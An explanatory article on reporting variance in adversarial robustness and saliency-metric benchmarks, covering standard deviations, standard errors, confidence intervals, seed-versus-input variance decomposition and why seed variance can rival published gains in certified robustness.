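# Variance across repeated runs in adversarial robustness benchmarks and saliency metrics

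## What the number after the ± sign measures

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving the right output when somebody deliberately alters its input. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of several classes such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, and that the model now gets wrong. Researchers in explainability study why a model gave a particular output. Their most common tool for images is the saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. Both groups publish tables of averages, and many of the averages are followed by a ± sign and a second number.

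In a robustness table, each row is usually a model or a training method, and each column is an attack at a certain perturbation size. The perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the L∞ norm, for example, no pixel may change by more than ε. The entry is often robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A failed attack does not prove that a better one would also fail, so some researchers instead report certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a program called a verifier proves that no perturbation up to ε changes the prediction. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, formally require the verifier to show that the network assigns every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε to the same class as the input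 x.

Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tried to certify 100 test images for each. At ε = 0.007 they report a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The networks had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In training, these choices are typically the initial weights and the order of the data.

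A table of explanation quality looks much the same, with saliency methods in the rows and saliency metrics in the columns. A saliency metric scores a saliency map, for example by removing the highest-scored pixels and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. Such metrics are meant to measure how well the map reflects what the model computes, which Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) call fidelity in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* and other researchers call faithfulness. Tomsett's team scored four saliency methods, and an edge detector that doesn't use the model, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The scores differed widely from image to image.

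The 28.9 that Le and Cao report is the spread across ten trainings, while the width that Tomsett and colleagues observed is the spread across images, since they used a single trained network throughout. A reader who sees "0.40 ± 0.28" in a table cannot tell from the sign whether 0.28 is a spread across trainings, a spread across images, or the uncertainty of the mean.

### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

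Take n measurements x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄. Their standard deviation (SD) is

SD = √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

and it measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean. The divisor is n − 1 because the formula uses the mean of the sample in place of the unknown mean of the population. As *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains, anyone who has that mean and all the values but one can work out the last, so only n − 1 of the deviations are free to vary.

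Collecting more data improves the estimate of an SD but does not shrink the SD itself. With only a handful of runs, the estimate can be very poor. For three values from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the true SD extends from about half the computed SD to more than six times it.

The standard error (SE) is the uncertainty of the mean:

SE = SD / √n

*Error bars*, course notes on machine learning from the University of Edinburgh, derives the formula for the standard error (SE). Variances of independent values add, so the sum of n values has n times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides its variance by n², which leaves the original variance divided by n. The SE is the square root of that, or the standard deviation (SD) divided by √n. For the ten networks of Le and Cao, an SD of 28.9 points gives an SE of 9.1. With 10,000 images, the SE is one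 hundredth of the SD, which is why the confidence intervals that Tomsett and colleagues drew around their means are barely visible even though the scores vary widely.

All of this assumes that the values are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that when the questions in a language-model test come in related groups, a standard error that accounts for the grouping can be more than three times as large as one that ignores it. Several photographs of the same animal in a test set would cause the same problem.

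A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would cover the true mean in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. For roughly normal data it is

x̄ ± t × SE

where t is about 1.96 for large samples and grows as n falls: 2.26 for ten values, 4.30 for three. The range x̄ ± SE is itself a confidence interval, only a weak one. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, puts its coverage at 68% in large samples and only 58% at n = 3, a sample size that machine-learning papers use often when the values are training runs.

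Fields differ in which of these they report after the ±. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, finds mostly SDs in clinical articles and mostly SEs in basic science. The SE is the usual choice in experimental psychology, according to *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs*, while the paper on molecular modelling defines an error bar as a picture of a confidence interval. Machine learning has no settled convention. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, papers sometimes show the SD of results under different conditions and sometimes the SE from a finite test set, without making clear which.

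A cell that reads 0.40 (0.10) is as ambiguous as one that reads 0.40 ± 0.10 unless the caption explains it, because recommendations differ on what belongs in the brackets. *“Mean ± SEM” or “Mean (SD)”?* (2010), a letter in a medical journal, objects that authors choose the SE because it is smaller and makes their measurements look more precise. It recommends dropping the ± and printing the SD in brackets after the mean. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also recommends brackets, but for the SE.

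The checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), requires authors to make clear whether an error bar is an SD or an SE and which source of variation it captures, such as initialization or the split between training and test data. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of how scores for image generators vary, does both. It reports the SD across the means of different training seeds in one column and the SD of repeated sampling within a seed in another, with a different symbol for each.

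### Three trainings and four images

A small invented table shows how much the quantities that the ± number might report can differ. Suppose a researcher trains the same network three times with different seeds, applies one saliency method to four test images each time, and scores each map with a metric from 0 to 1.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D | Mean over images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
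| Seed 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Seed 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Seed 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean over seeds | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The overall mean is 0.40. The three seed means, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, have an SD of 0.10. The four image means have an SD of √(0.24 / 3) = 0.28. Dividing these SDs by √3 and √4, respectively, gives SEs of 0.06 and 0.14. A paper could report any of these four numbers after "0.40 ±", although each measures something different.

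| Printed result | Quantity after the ± | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 ± 0.10 | SD of the seed means | How much would the average on these four images differ from one training to another? |
| 0.40 ± 0.28 | SD of the image means | How much do images differ from one another, after averaging over the three trainings? |
| 0.40 ± 0.06 | SE over seeds | How well do three trainings pin down the average of all possible trainings, on these four images? |
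| 0.40 ± 0.14 | SE over images | How well do four images pin down the average over all images of this kind, for these three networks? |

Someone who plans to train the network once and use it needs the 0.10, while someone who wants to know whether the explanation of the next picture is likely to be as good as the average needs the 0.28. Neither SE would help them, because both SEs describe averages and these people are dealing with a single network or a single picture.

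Confidence intervals give two more possible values for the number after the ± sign. The half-width is 0.25 for three seeds (t = 4.30) and 0.45 for four images (t = 3.18). The same twelve scores, with the same mean, could therefore be correctly reported with a number as small as 0.06 or as large as 0.45. The interval for four images begins at −0.05, although the metric cannot fall below zero. The NeurIPS checklist cautions against symmetric error bars that go out of range like this.

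The twelve scores are not independent. All three scores for image A are high because image A is easy for this method, and all four scores for seed 1 are a little higher than the other seeds' scores on the same images because that training run went well. An SE for the overall mean has to account for both effects. Dividing the SD of all twelve scores by √12 gives 0.27 / √12 = 0.08, but this treats the scores as independent and answers none of the four questions.

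### Taking the score apart

The usual way to do so is an additive model:

score = overall mean + seed effect + input effect + seed-by-input interaction

The seed effect is how much one training run raises or lowers the score on every input. The input effect is how much one input raises or lowers the score in every run. The interaction is the remainder, which is specific to one run on one input. In the invented table, seed 1 scores 0.9 on image A, which is the sum of the overall mean (0.4), the seed effect (0.1), the input effect (0.4) and the interaction (0). The interaction is zero in every other cell too, because changing the seed moves the scores of all four images by the same amount. If seed 1 had scored 0.7 on image A and 0.5 on image B, its mean would still be 0.5, but some of the spread would be interaction. Its score would be higher on image B, and lower on image A, than the seed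 and input effects alone would give.

Suppose the seeds and the inputs are both random samples, and every seed meets every input. With V for the variance of each effect, S seeds and N inputs, the variance of the overall mean is

variance of the mean = V(seed)/S + V(input)/N + V(interaction)/(S × N)

Each divisor is the number of separate draws that go into the average. Each of the S seed effects is shared by all N cells in its row, so averaging across the row does not reduce it. Likewise, all S cells in a column share one of the N input effects. Only the interaction has a separate draw in each of the S × N cells. The square root of the sum is the SE of the overall mean when the claim covers both new trainings and new inputs.

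For the invented table, V(seed) is 0.01 and V(input) is 0.08. The formula gives a variance of 0.01/3 + 0.08/4 = 0.023. Its square root, the SE, is 0.15, about twice the SE calculated by treating the twelve scores as independent.

When the interaction is not zero, the variance of the observed seed means is V(seed) + V(interaction)/N, which slightly overstates the seed effect. The variance of the image means likewise includes V(interaction)/S. Adding the squares of the two SEs would therefore count the interaction twice.

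The researcher could collect ten times as many scores, 120 in total, by adding either seeds or images. Thirty seeds on the same four images reduce the SE from 0.153 to 0.143, while three seeds on forty images reduce it to 0.073, because the images contribute more of the uncertainty than the seeds do. The SE cannot fall below 0.14 with four images or below 0.06 with three seeds, since increasing one does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the other.

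Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, found the second floor in an experiment large enough to estimate every term. The agent had to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world. Reveron-Fonseca trained each of two kinds of network with 30 seeds and tested every run on the same 64 maps, which correspond to the images above. Each trained agent chose its moves partly at random, so the same agent could succeed on a map once and fail the next time. Three replays of every map made it possible to separate this noise from the interaction, which can't be done with a single score per cell. The noise adds a fourth term to the formula, V(noise)/(S × N × R) for R replays. An attack with random starting points would add a term of the same form to the formula for a robustness table.

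For the network without memory, V(map) was 0.0911 and V(seed) was 0.0032. A 95% interval over seeds put its success rate between 55.9% and 61.7%, or roughly ±3 points, but that interval applies only to those 64 maps. The interval for maps in general is much wider, because the map term alone, 0.0911/64, corresponds to about ±7.4 points. Adding seeds therefore could not bring the result within the ±5 points that Reveron-Fonseca had set as a target. By the same formula, meeting that target would take about 140 maps, even with unlimited seeds.

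In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 questions, which implies a sampling error of ±3.4 points. For weeks they attributed the missing gains to their training data and built new corpora to fix the problem. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and obtained scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, an SD of 4.4 points. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the gap between the best and worst of these runs. Using four times as many questions would have halved the sampling error but not reduced the variation between training runs.

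### Which terms belong in the error bar

Not every claim needs every term in the formula. If a hospital wants to know how its one trained network will do on new scans, the seed term drops out because other seeds are irrelevant. If a claim concerns only the fixed images of a benchmark, the input term drops out. Most papers make broader claims, such as that a training method makes networks more robust or that one saliency method explains better than another. These claims are meant to apply to new training runs and new images. The tested images are then only a random sample of the ones that could have been used, in the terms of *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists.

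Brain-imaging studies have the same problem, with participants in place of seeds. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) examines studies in which many participants view the same few pictures or words. The standard analysis treats the participants as a sample but the pictures as fixed, so its conclusions hold only for those pictures. In simulations where the pictures varied moderately, treating them as a sample too lowered the standardized effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 pictures, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 pictures. Recruiting more participants made the overstatement worse because it shrank the variance term that the standard analysis reports but not the one it omits. Similarly, in the invented table, going from three seeds to thirty lowers the SE over seeds from 0.06 to 0.02, but the full SE only from 0.15 to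 0.14.

A paper that reports one trained network's score on thousands of images makes the opposite omission, leaving out the variance between seeds. With the variances of the invented table, one seed and 10,000 images, the SE over images would be 0.003. The full SE for a claim about the training method would be 0.10, about 35 times as large, and nearly all of it would come from the seed effect, which can't be estimated from a single training run. The bootstrap, which recomputes the average on many random redraws of the test items, doesn't solve this problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which subtracts the results of one independently trained model from those of another, explains that redrawing the items holds the trained models fixed, so the interval accounts for a different set of test items but not for another training run.

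That study pools the SD across seeds from the configurations that were trained several times and adds it to the intervals of those trained only once. This is surely better than leaving the term out, but it assumes that all configurations vary equally from seed to seed. Le and Cao's results on MNIST give some reason for caution. With the same ten networks and the same 100 images, the SD across seeds fell from 28.9 points at ε = 0.007 to 20.5 points at ε = 0.008.

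## Why a standard deviation can be as large as the mean

At ε = 0.008, Le and Cao found an SD of 20.5 points, almost as large as the mean of 22.3%. An SD this large can have several ordinary causes and isn't necessarily a sign of careless measurement. Some of these causes make the SD almost uninformative, while others point to something important about the model or the metric.

### The largest SD a score can have

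Most of the scores in these tables lie on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 100%. If every value lies between a and b, and the mean is m, then

SD ≤ √[(m − a)(b − m)]

To see why, take any value x on the scale. Neither x − a nor b − x can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. The average of that product over all the values works out to (m − a)(b − m) minus the variance, so the variance is at most (m − a)(b − m). The SD reaches this ceiling only if every value sits at one end of the scale or the other. (With the divisor n − 1, the SD of a small sample can exceed the ceiling slightly, by about 5% for ten values.)

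For scores between 0 and 1, the largest possible standard deviation (SD) is 0.50 when the mean is 0.5, 0.40 when it is 0.2 and 0.30 when it is 0.1. This maximum falls more slowly than the mean, so the SD can be several times the mean when scores are low. When the mean is above 0.5, the SD is always smaller than the mean.

### One yes or no per image

When a researcher attacks a single image, the model either still classifies it correctly, which counts as 1, or doesn't, which counts as 0. Every value is at an end of the scale, so the SD across images always equals the ceiling. If a share p of the images survives the attack,

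SD = √[p(1 − p)] and SD/mean = √[(1 − p)/p]

If each image scores 1 when it survives the attack and 0 when it doesn't, the standard deviation of the scores exceeds their mean whenever fewer than half the images survive. If one image in ten survives, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.30, three times the mean.

Every model with a robust accuracy of 10% has the same per-image SD of 0.30, so reporting the SD adds no information. The ratio of the SD to the mean also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Counting the attacks that succeed instead of the images that survive gives a mean of 0.90 with the same SD, which is now a third of the mean. The SE is more useful here because it depends on the number of images. For 1,000 images it is 0.0095, or about one percentage point.

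### Many images close to the same threshold

The SD across networks needs a different explanation, because each network contributes a percentage rather than a 0 or a 1. Each image has a safe radius, the largest ε at which no perturbation changes the network's correct answer. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call this the critical ε. They estimated it for up to 100 training and 100 test images on each of 12 MNIST networks, running a verifier repeatedly to narrow down 200 possible values of ε. Among images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation, robust accuracy at a given ε is the share whose safe radius is at least ε.

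If many images have similar safe radii, robust accuracy falls steeply around that value of ε. A small difference between two networks then moves many images across the line at once. Suppose three networks have median safe radii of 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011, and that in each network about two thirds of the images lie within a factor of 1.2 of the median. If the radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal one, the robust accuracies are:

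| Median safe radius | ε = 0.006 | ε = 0.010 | ε = 0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 98.7% | 28% | 0.8% |
| 0.010 | 99.7% | 50% | 3.2% |
| 0.011 | 100.0% | 70% | 9.3% |
| Mean | 99.5% | 49% | 4.4% |
| SD (points) | 0.7 | 21 | 4.4 |

The networks are the same in every column, and their typical radii differ by only about 10%. Testing them at 0.006 would show almost no variation. At 0.010 the SD is 21 points, and at 0.014 it is smaller but equals the mean. The SD across Le and Cao's MNIST networks likewise peaked at the middle of three values of ε, while the mean dropped from 81.6% to 22.3%.

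The choice of ε can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Bosman and colleagues compared two networks on training images. At ε = 0.012, the first had a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first had 49% and the second 66%.

The example uses a log-normal distribution for convenience. Bosman's team could not reject it for 11 of their 12 networks, but with so few images per network the test would miss moderate departures from it. Most of the networks they trained to resist attacks did not fit it. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), which used approximate radii, found the radii compatible with a normal distribution for 25 networks and incompatible for 9. The argument about thresholds works with any of these distributions, as long as many images have radii close to the tested ε.

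### Averages close to zero

Dividing an SD by a mean makes sense only if zero is the lowest possible value. Suppose a researcher scores two saliency methods on five images and subtracts one score from the other, which gives 0.04, −0.02, 0.03, −0.03 and 0.03. The mean difference is 0.01 and the SD is 0.032, more than three times as large, although the two methods never differ by more than 0.04 on any image. The ratio is large only because the mean is small, and it would grow without limit as the mean approached zero. It is more useful to compare the mean with its SE. Here the SE is 0.014, which is larger than the mean, so five images are too few to show which method scores higher on average.

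Correlations have the same problem because they run from −1 to 1. Five correlations of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and 0 have a mean of 0.02 and an SD of 0.38, so the SD is 19 times the mean. Adding 1 to each and halving the result puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is then 0.51 and the SD 0.19, so the SD is only 0.38 times the mean, although the images and maps are the same. Comparing the SD with its ceiling avoids this problem, because the SD is 38% of the ceiling on both scales.

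### A long tail to the right

Some metrics are ratios, such as the change in a saliency map divided by the change in the input that caused it. A ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. If the map changes by 0.2 for each of four images, and the inputs change by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the scores are 0.5, 1, 2 and 20. Their mean is 5.9, which is higher than three of the four scores, and their SD is 9.4. The median, 1.5, describes a typical image much better. Distances, such as the safe radii above, can be skewed in the same way because they cannot fall below zero but can be very large. For skewed data, *Common mistakes in biostatistics* recommends the median and the interquartile range, which is the range of the middle half of the values.

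A reader can often detect skew without seeing the data. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, propose a "95% range check". About 95% of the values in a normal distribution lie within two SDs of the mean, so if a quantity can't be negative but its mean minus two SDs is below zero, its distribution isn't normal. A score of 0.2 ± 0.3 (mean ± SD) clearly fails the check, because the range would be −0.4 to 0.8 and a normal distribution would put a quarter of the values below zero.

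Limpert and Stahel found this same pair of numbers in a study of photosynthesis. They redescribed it with a log-normal distribution, which needs only the printed mean and SD:

ω = 1 + (SD/mean)² = 1 + 1.5² = 3.25

geometric mean = mean/√ω = 0.2/1.80 = 0.11

multiplicative SD = exp(√ln ω) = 2.96

The geometric mean of a log-normal distribution, here 0.11, is also its median. Dividing and multiplying it by the geometric standard deviation, 2.96, gives a range of 0.04 to 0.33, which contains about two thirds of the values. Dividing and multiplying by 2.96 again gives the 95% range, 0.013 to 0.97, which no longer includes impossible values. About 70% of the values are below the mean of 0.2.

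Limpert and Stahel treat a failed check as evidence of skew, but for scores with an upper limit this goes too far. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 0.29. They fail the check, since 0.5 − 0.58 is negative, and yet they are perfectly symmetrical. Skew becomes unavoidable only once the SD exceeds the mean. According to *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments*, a non-negative quantity with a given mean and SD is least skewed when it takes just two values, one of them zero. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the SD, so it is zero for symmetrical data and positive when the longer tail is on the right. For the two-value case it comes to

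minimum skewness = SD/mean − mean/SD

which is positive whenever the SD is larger than the mean. For 0.2 ± 0.3 it is 1.5 − 0.67 = 0.83, so these scores must be skewed to the right whatever else is true of them.

The exact shape of the score distribution remains unknown. The log-normal distribution above has a median of 0.11, and under it most images get a low but positive score. A metric that gave 69% of images a score of 0 and the other 31% a score of 0.65 would also have a mean of 0.2 and an SD of 0.3, but its median would be 0, and it would fail completely on most images. A log-normal distribution can't describe these scores, because zero has no logarithm. A histogram would distinguish the two cases.

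All of this applies only if the number after the ± is an SD. If it is an SE, the same check can miss severe skew. Limpert and Stahel give the example of a cell count of 0.25 ± 0.16 from three measurements. The 0.16 is an SE, so the SD is 0.16 × √3 ≈ 0.28, which is larger than the mean.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Suppose a researcher trains ten networks, and five reach a robust accuracy of 50% while the other five end at 0%. The mean is 25% and the SD is 26 points, though every network is 25 points away from the mean. If only two of the ten succeed, the mean is 10% and the SD is 21 points, about twice the mean. Neither the mean nor the SD shows how often training works or how accurate the network is when it does, which are the useful facts.

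A standard deviation can be as large as the mean in adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks by attacking its training images as it learns. Strong attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) change the image in many small steps, which makes training slow. Researchers can save time by training against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term *catastrophic overfitting* for a failure of FGSM training in which the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%.

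*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports such a drop on CIFAR-10. In one pass through the training data, robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network still resisted FGSM, so nothing in the training loop looked wrong. When Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 25 batches, the fall took only 75 batches.

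Pan's stronger fast method collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10, much like the ten invented networks. Pan then added a safeguard that monitors robust accuracy on held-out images and, if accuracy drops too far, resets the network's weights to a running average of their recent values. No runs collapsed with the safeguard, and four seeds gave 50.45 ± 0.20% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports similarly small spreads under AutoAttack, 44.54 ± 0.24% and 42.80 ± 0.58% for two fast methods at ε = 8/255, which are too small to include a collapsed run. In this kind of training, a spread of 20 points or more is a reason to look for failed runs before attributing it to ordinary variation between seeds.

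A small spread doesn't rule out failure, because all the runs may have failed. Plain FGSM training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three seeds that Pan tracked through that period (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Stopping training at epoch 20 could have produced a mix of robust and collapsed networks.

Reported accuracy also depends on which version of the network is tested. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both the best version saved during training and the final one. For a variant of FGSM training with random starting points, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 17.85% for the best version and 0.00% for the final one. The paper's table has a separate column for whether training ended in catastrophic overfitting, so readers don't have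 to guess this from an average.

### How poorly a few runs estimate an SD

Even when all the runs are of one kind, a few of them pin down the SD poorly, as the earlier interval for three values showed. If the values come from a normal distribution, (n − 1) × SD² divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared standard normal values. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the true SD:

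from SD × √[(n − 1)/χ²(97.5%)] to SD × √[(n − 1)/χ²(2.5%)]

The two χ² terms are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of that distribution. For three runs they are 7.38 and 0.051, so the interval goes from √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.051) = 6.3 times the observed SD.

| Runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the observed SD | Interval if the observed SD is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 1.0 to 12.6 points |
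| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 5.7 points |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.4 to 3.7 points |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 1.6 to 2.7 points |

The confidence interval for an SD estimated from three runs is lopsided, so the estimate is much more likely to be far too low than far too high. Estimating an SD to within 10% takes nearly 200 runs.

Papers sometimes describe one training method as more stable than another because its SD is smaller. With three runs each, the larger SD has to be more than six times the smaller for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten runs each, it has to be about twice the smaller. Le and Cao applied a chi-squared test to an SD of 11.8 points from ten networks trained on images of Mars. They could show that the true SD exceeds 8.5 points, but not that it exceeds 9.85.

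These calculations assume a normal distribution, as the university workbook *Interval estimation for the variance* notes, but scores on a fixed scale may not fit that assumption. In the invented table of three training runs and four images, the seed means had an SD of 0.10, which gives an interval for the true SD from 0.05 to 0.63. A score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.40 can't have a true SD above 0.49, so the part of the interval above 0.49 is impossible.

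Occasional failures are a more serious problem. If one training run in ten collapses, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, five runs 59% of the time and ten runs 35% of the time. When all the runs succeed, the observed SD may be a fraction of a point and the chi-squared interval around it will be narrow, even though the next run has a one-in-ten chance of ending at zero.

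## Retraining the same model with a different random seed

A collapsed run is easy to recognise if someone checks for it, but the seed can also have a subtler effect. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks classified digits with similar accuracy, yet the share of images that the verifier could certify differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst networks.

### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

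Le and Cao used a ResNet, a type of image classifier in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers. Their network had only four layers because verification is very slow on large networks. The ten MNIST copies used the seeds 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Le and Cao trained another ten copies to detect frost in NASA photographs of the surface of Mars, which were reduced to the size and greyscale of MNIST digits. They used ordinary training, which does not reward resistance to attacks. Each run ended when test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars.

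Le and Cao then ran a verifier called α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images of each dataset, allowing five minutes per proof. α,β-CROWN computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every perturbation up to ε. When the bounds are too loose to prove anything, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each of them.

| Dataset | ε | Mean certified (%) | SD across ten seeds (points) |
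|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The SD of the networks' accuracy was 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. Le and Cao calculate that certified robustness on MNIST varied 360 to 500 times as much as accuracy. This ratio is a poor guide to the effect of seeds in general, because Le and Cao stopped every run at the same accuracy, which kept the SD of accuracy small by design. The experiment does establish that accuracy alone is not enough to tell which of these networks are robust.

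A verifier may fail to certify an image that no attacker could exploit, because it ran out of time. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods for certified robustness, reports an extreme case. MNIST networks trained against PGD attacks classified 98.97% of the test images correctly under attack at ε = 0.1, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Le and Cao report only the number of proofs, so part of their spread could come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify, although their networks were small and their values of ε much lower.

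### How far apart the networks really were

The ten MNIST networks probably had quite similar safe radii, even though their shares of certified images had an SD of 28.9 points. Between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, the mean share fell by 59.3 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. At that rate, the SD corresponds to a shift of just under 0.001 in ε, which is very roughly 14% of 0.007.

This estimate is probably a little high. The mean curve averages ten curves that drop at different values of ε, so it is flatter than any single network's curve, and a steeper curve needs a smaller shift to move by 28.9 points. The log-normal model from the previous section gives a rough correction. If the typical radius varies by about 12% between networks, and the radii within a network vary by about as much between images, the model predicts an SD of 29 points at ε = 0.007. It also predicts 21 points at 0.006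 and 23 at 0.008, where Le and Cao observed 22.3 and 20.5.

The Mars networks had much smaller SDs, but the seed didn't necessarily affect them less. Raising ε by a third lowered the MNIST percentages by 59.3 points on average (from ε = 0.006 to 0.008) and the Mars percentages by only 13.7 (from 0.0006 to 0.0008). In the middle of each range, the SD was a little under half of that drop (28.9 points on MNIST and 6.3 on Mars). The seeds may have changed the typical radius by a similar proportion on both datasets, but changed the MNIST percentages more because so many MNIST images have nearly the same radius.

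Some of the spread on Mars may not be a seed effect. With 100 images, the interaction between seeds and images could by itself produce an SD of up to √(0.558 × 0.442 / 100), or 5.0 points, at ε = 0.0007. If it produced the full 5.0 points, the SD from the seed itself would be √(6.3² − 5.0²), or 3.9 points. The same correction would barely change the SD of 28.9 points on MNIST.

### The comparison with eleven published gains

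Le and Cao collected 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026 and noted the largest improvement each reported. These improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points. All are smaller than the largest SDs on MNIST (28.9) and Mars (11.8), and Le and Cao conclude that results in this field are probably unconvincing.

For Mars, the conclusion depends on one row of the table. The other five SDs lie between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 published gains are larger than 6.3. Le and Cao's chi-squared test, which put the true SD above 8.5 points (p = 0.046), used the largest of the six SDs. The largest of several estimates is more likely to be high by chance than one chosen in advance. Multiplying the p-value by six, a cautious correction for choosing among six SDs, gives 0.27.

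An SD is also the wrong quantity to set against a gain, because a gain is a difference between two results. If two methods have the same SD across seeds and the researcher trains each n times,

SE of the difference = SD × √(2/n)

With an SD of 6 points and one run per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 8.5 points, so a gain would have to be well above the SD to be distinguishable from luck. With ten runs per method, the standard error is 2.7 points, and a gain smaller than the SD could be convincing. Le and Cao's comparison of gains with the SD is therefore too lenient towards papers with one run per method and too strict towards papers that average many.

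A more serious problem is that the SDs come from a different kind of network. Le and Cao trained theirs only to classify images, whereas most of the papers propose ways to build or train networks that can be certified. Certified training on MNIST also usually aims at ε = 0.1 or 0.3, more than ten times the values in Le and Cao's experiment. Whether a gain of 5 points is convincing depends on how much the networks in the paper reporting it vary from seed to seed.

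### How much certified training varies

Several certified training methods build on interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP passes the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network at once and works out the lowest and highest value that each output could take. Training then reduces the error in the worst case that these bounds permit. *CTBENCH* retrained IBP and five related methods with three seeds each. On MNIST, the SDs of certified accuracy were between 0.03 and 0.10 points at ε = 0.1 and between 0.05 and 0.21 at ε = 0.3. They were larger on CIFAR-10, shown here for ε = 2/255:

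| Training method | Certified accuracy, mean ± SD over three seeds (%) |
|---|---|
| IBP | 55.32 ± 0.68 |
| CROWN-IBP | 56.69 ± 0.58 |
| TAPS | 61.37 ± 0.09 |
| SABR | 63.62 ± 0.22 |
| STAPS | 63.96 ± 0.27 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.00 ± 0.37 |

Three seeds give a poor estimate of any one of these SDs. If all six methods vary equally, which is doubtful, pooling them gives an SD of 0.42 points with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.70. Even without pooling, the upper limit for IBP's SD is about 4.3 points, far below the SDs that Le and Cao found on MNIST. The means are not close to 0 or 100%, so floor or ceiling effects can't explain the small SDs.

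A more likely explanation is that certified training leaves fewer images close to the threshold. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, all six methods certified the same 9,743 of the 10,000 test images and failed to certify the same 93. If the methods had failed independently, all six would have certified only about 9,062 images, and virtually no image would have failed under all six. The six networks agreed on 98% of the images despite their different training methods, which leaves few images whose result a new seed could change.

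Other sources support this, though in less detail. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) reports training two methods three more times on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and describes the variability as relatively small. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports similar results after retraining published configurations of four methods with different software.

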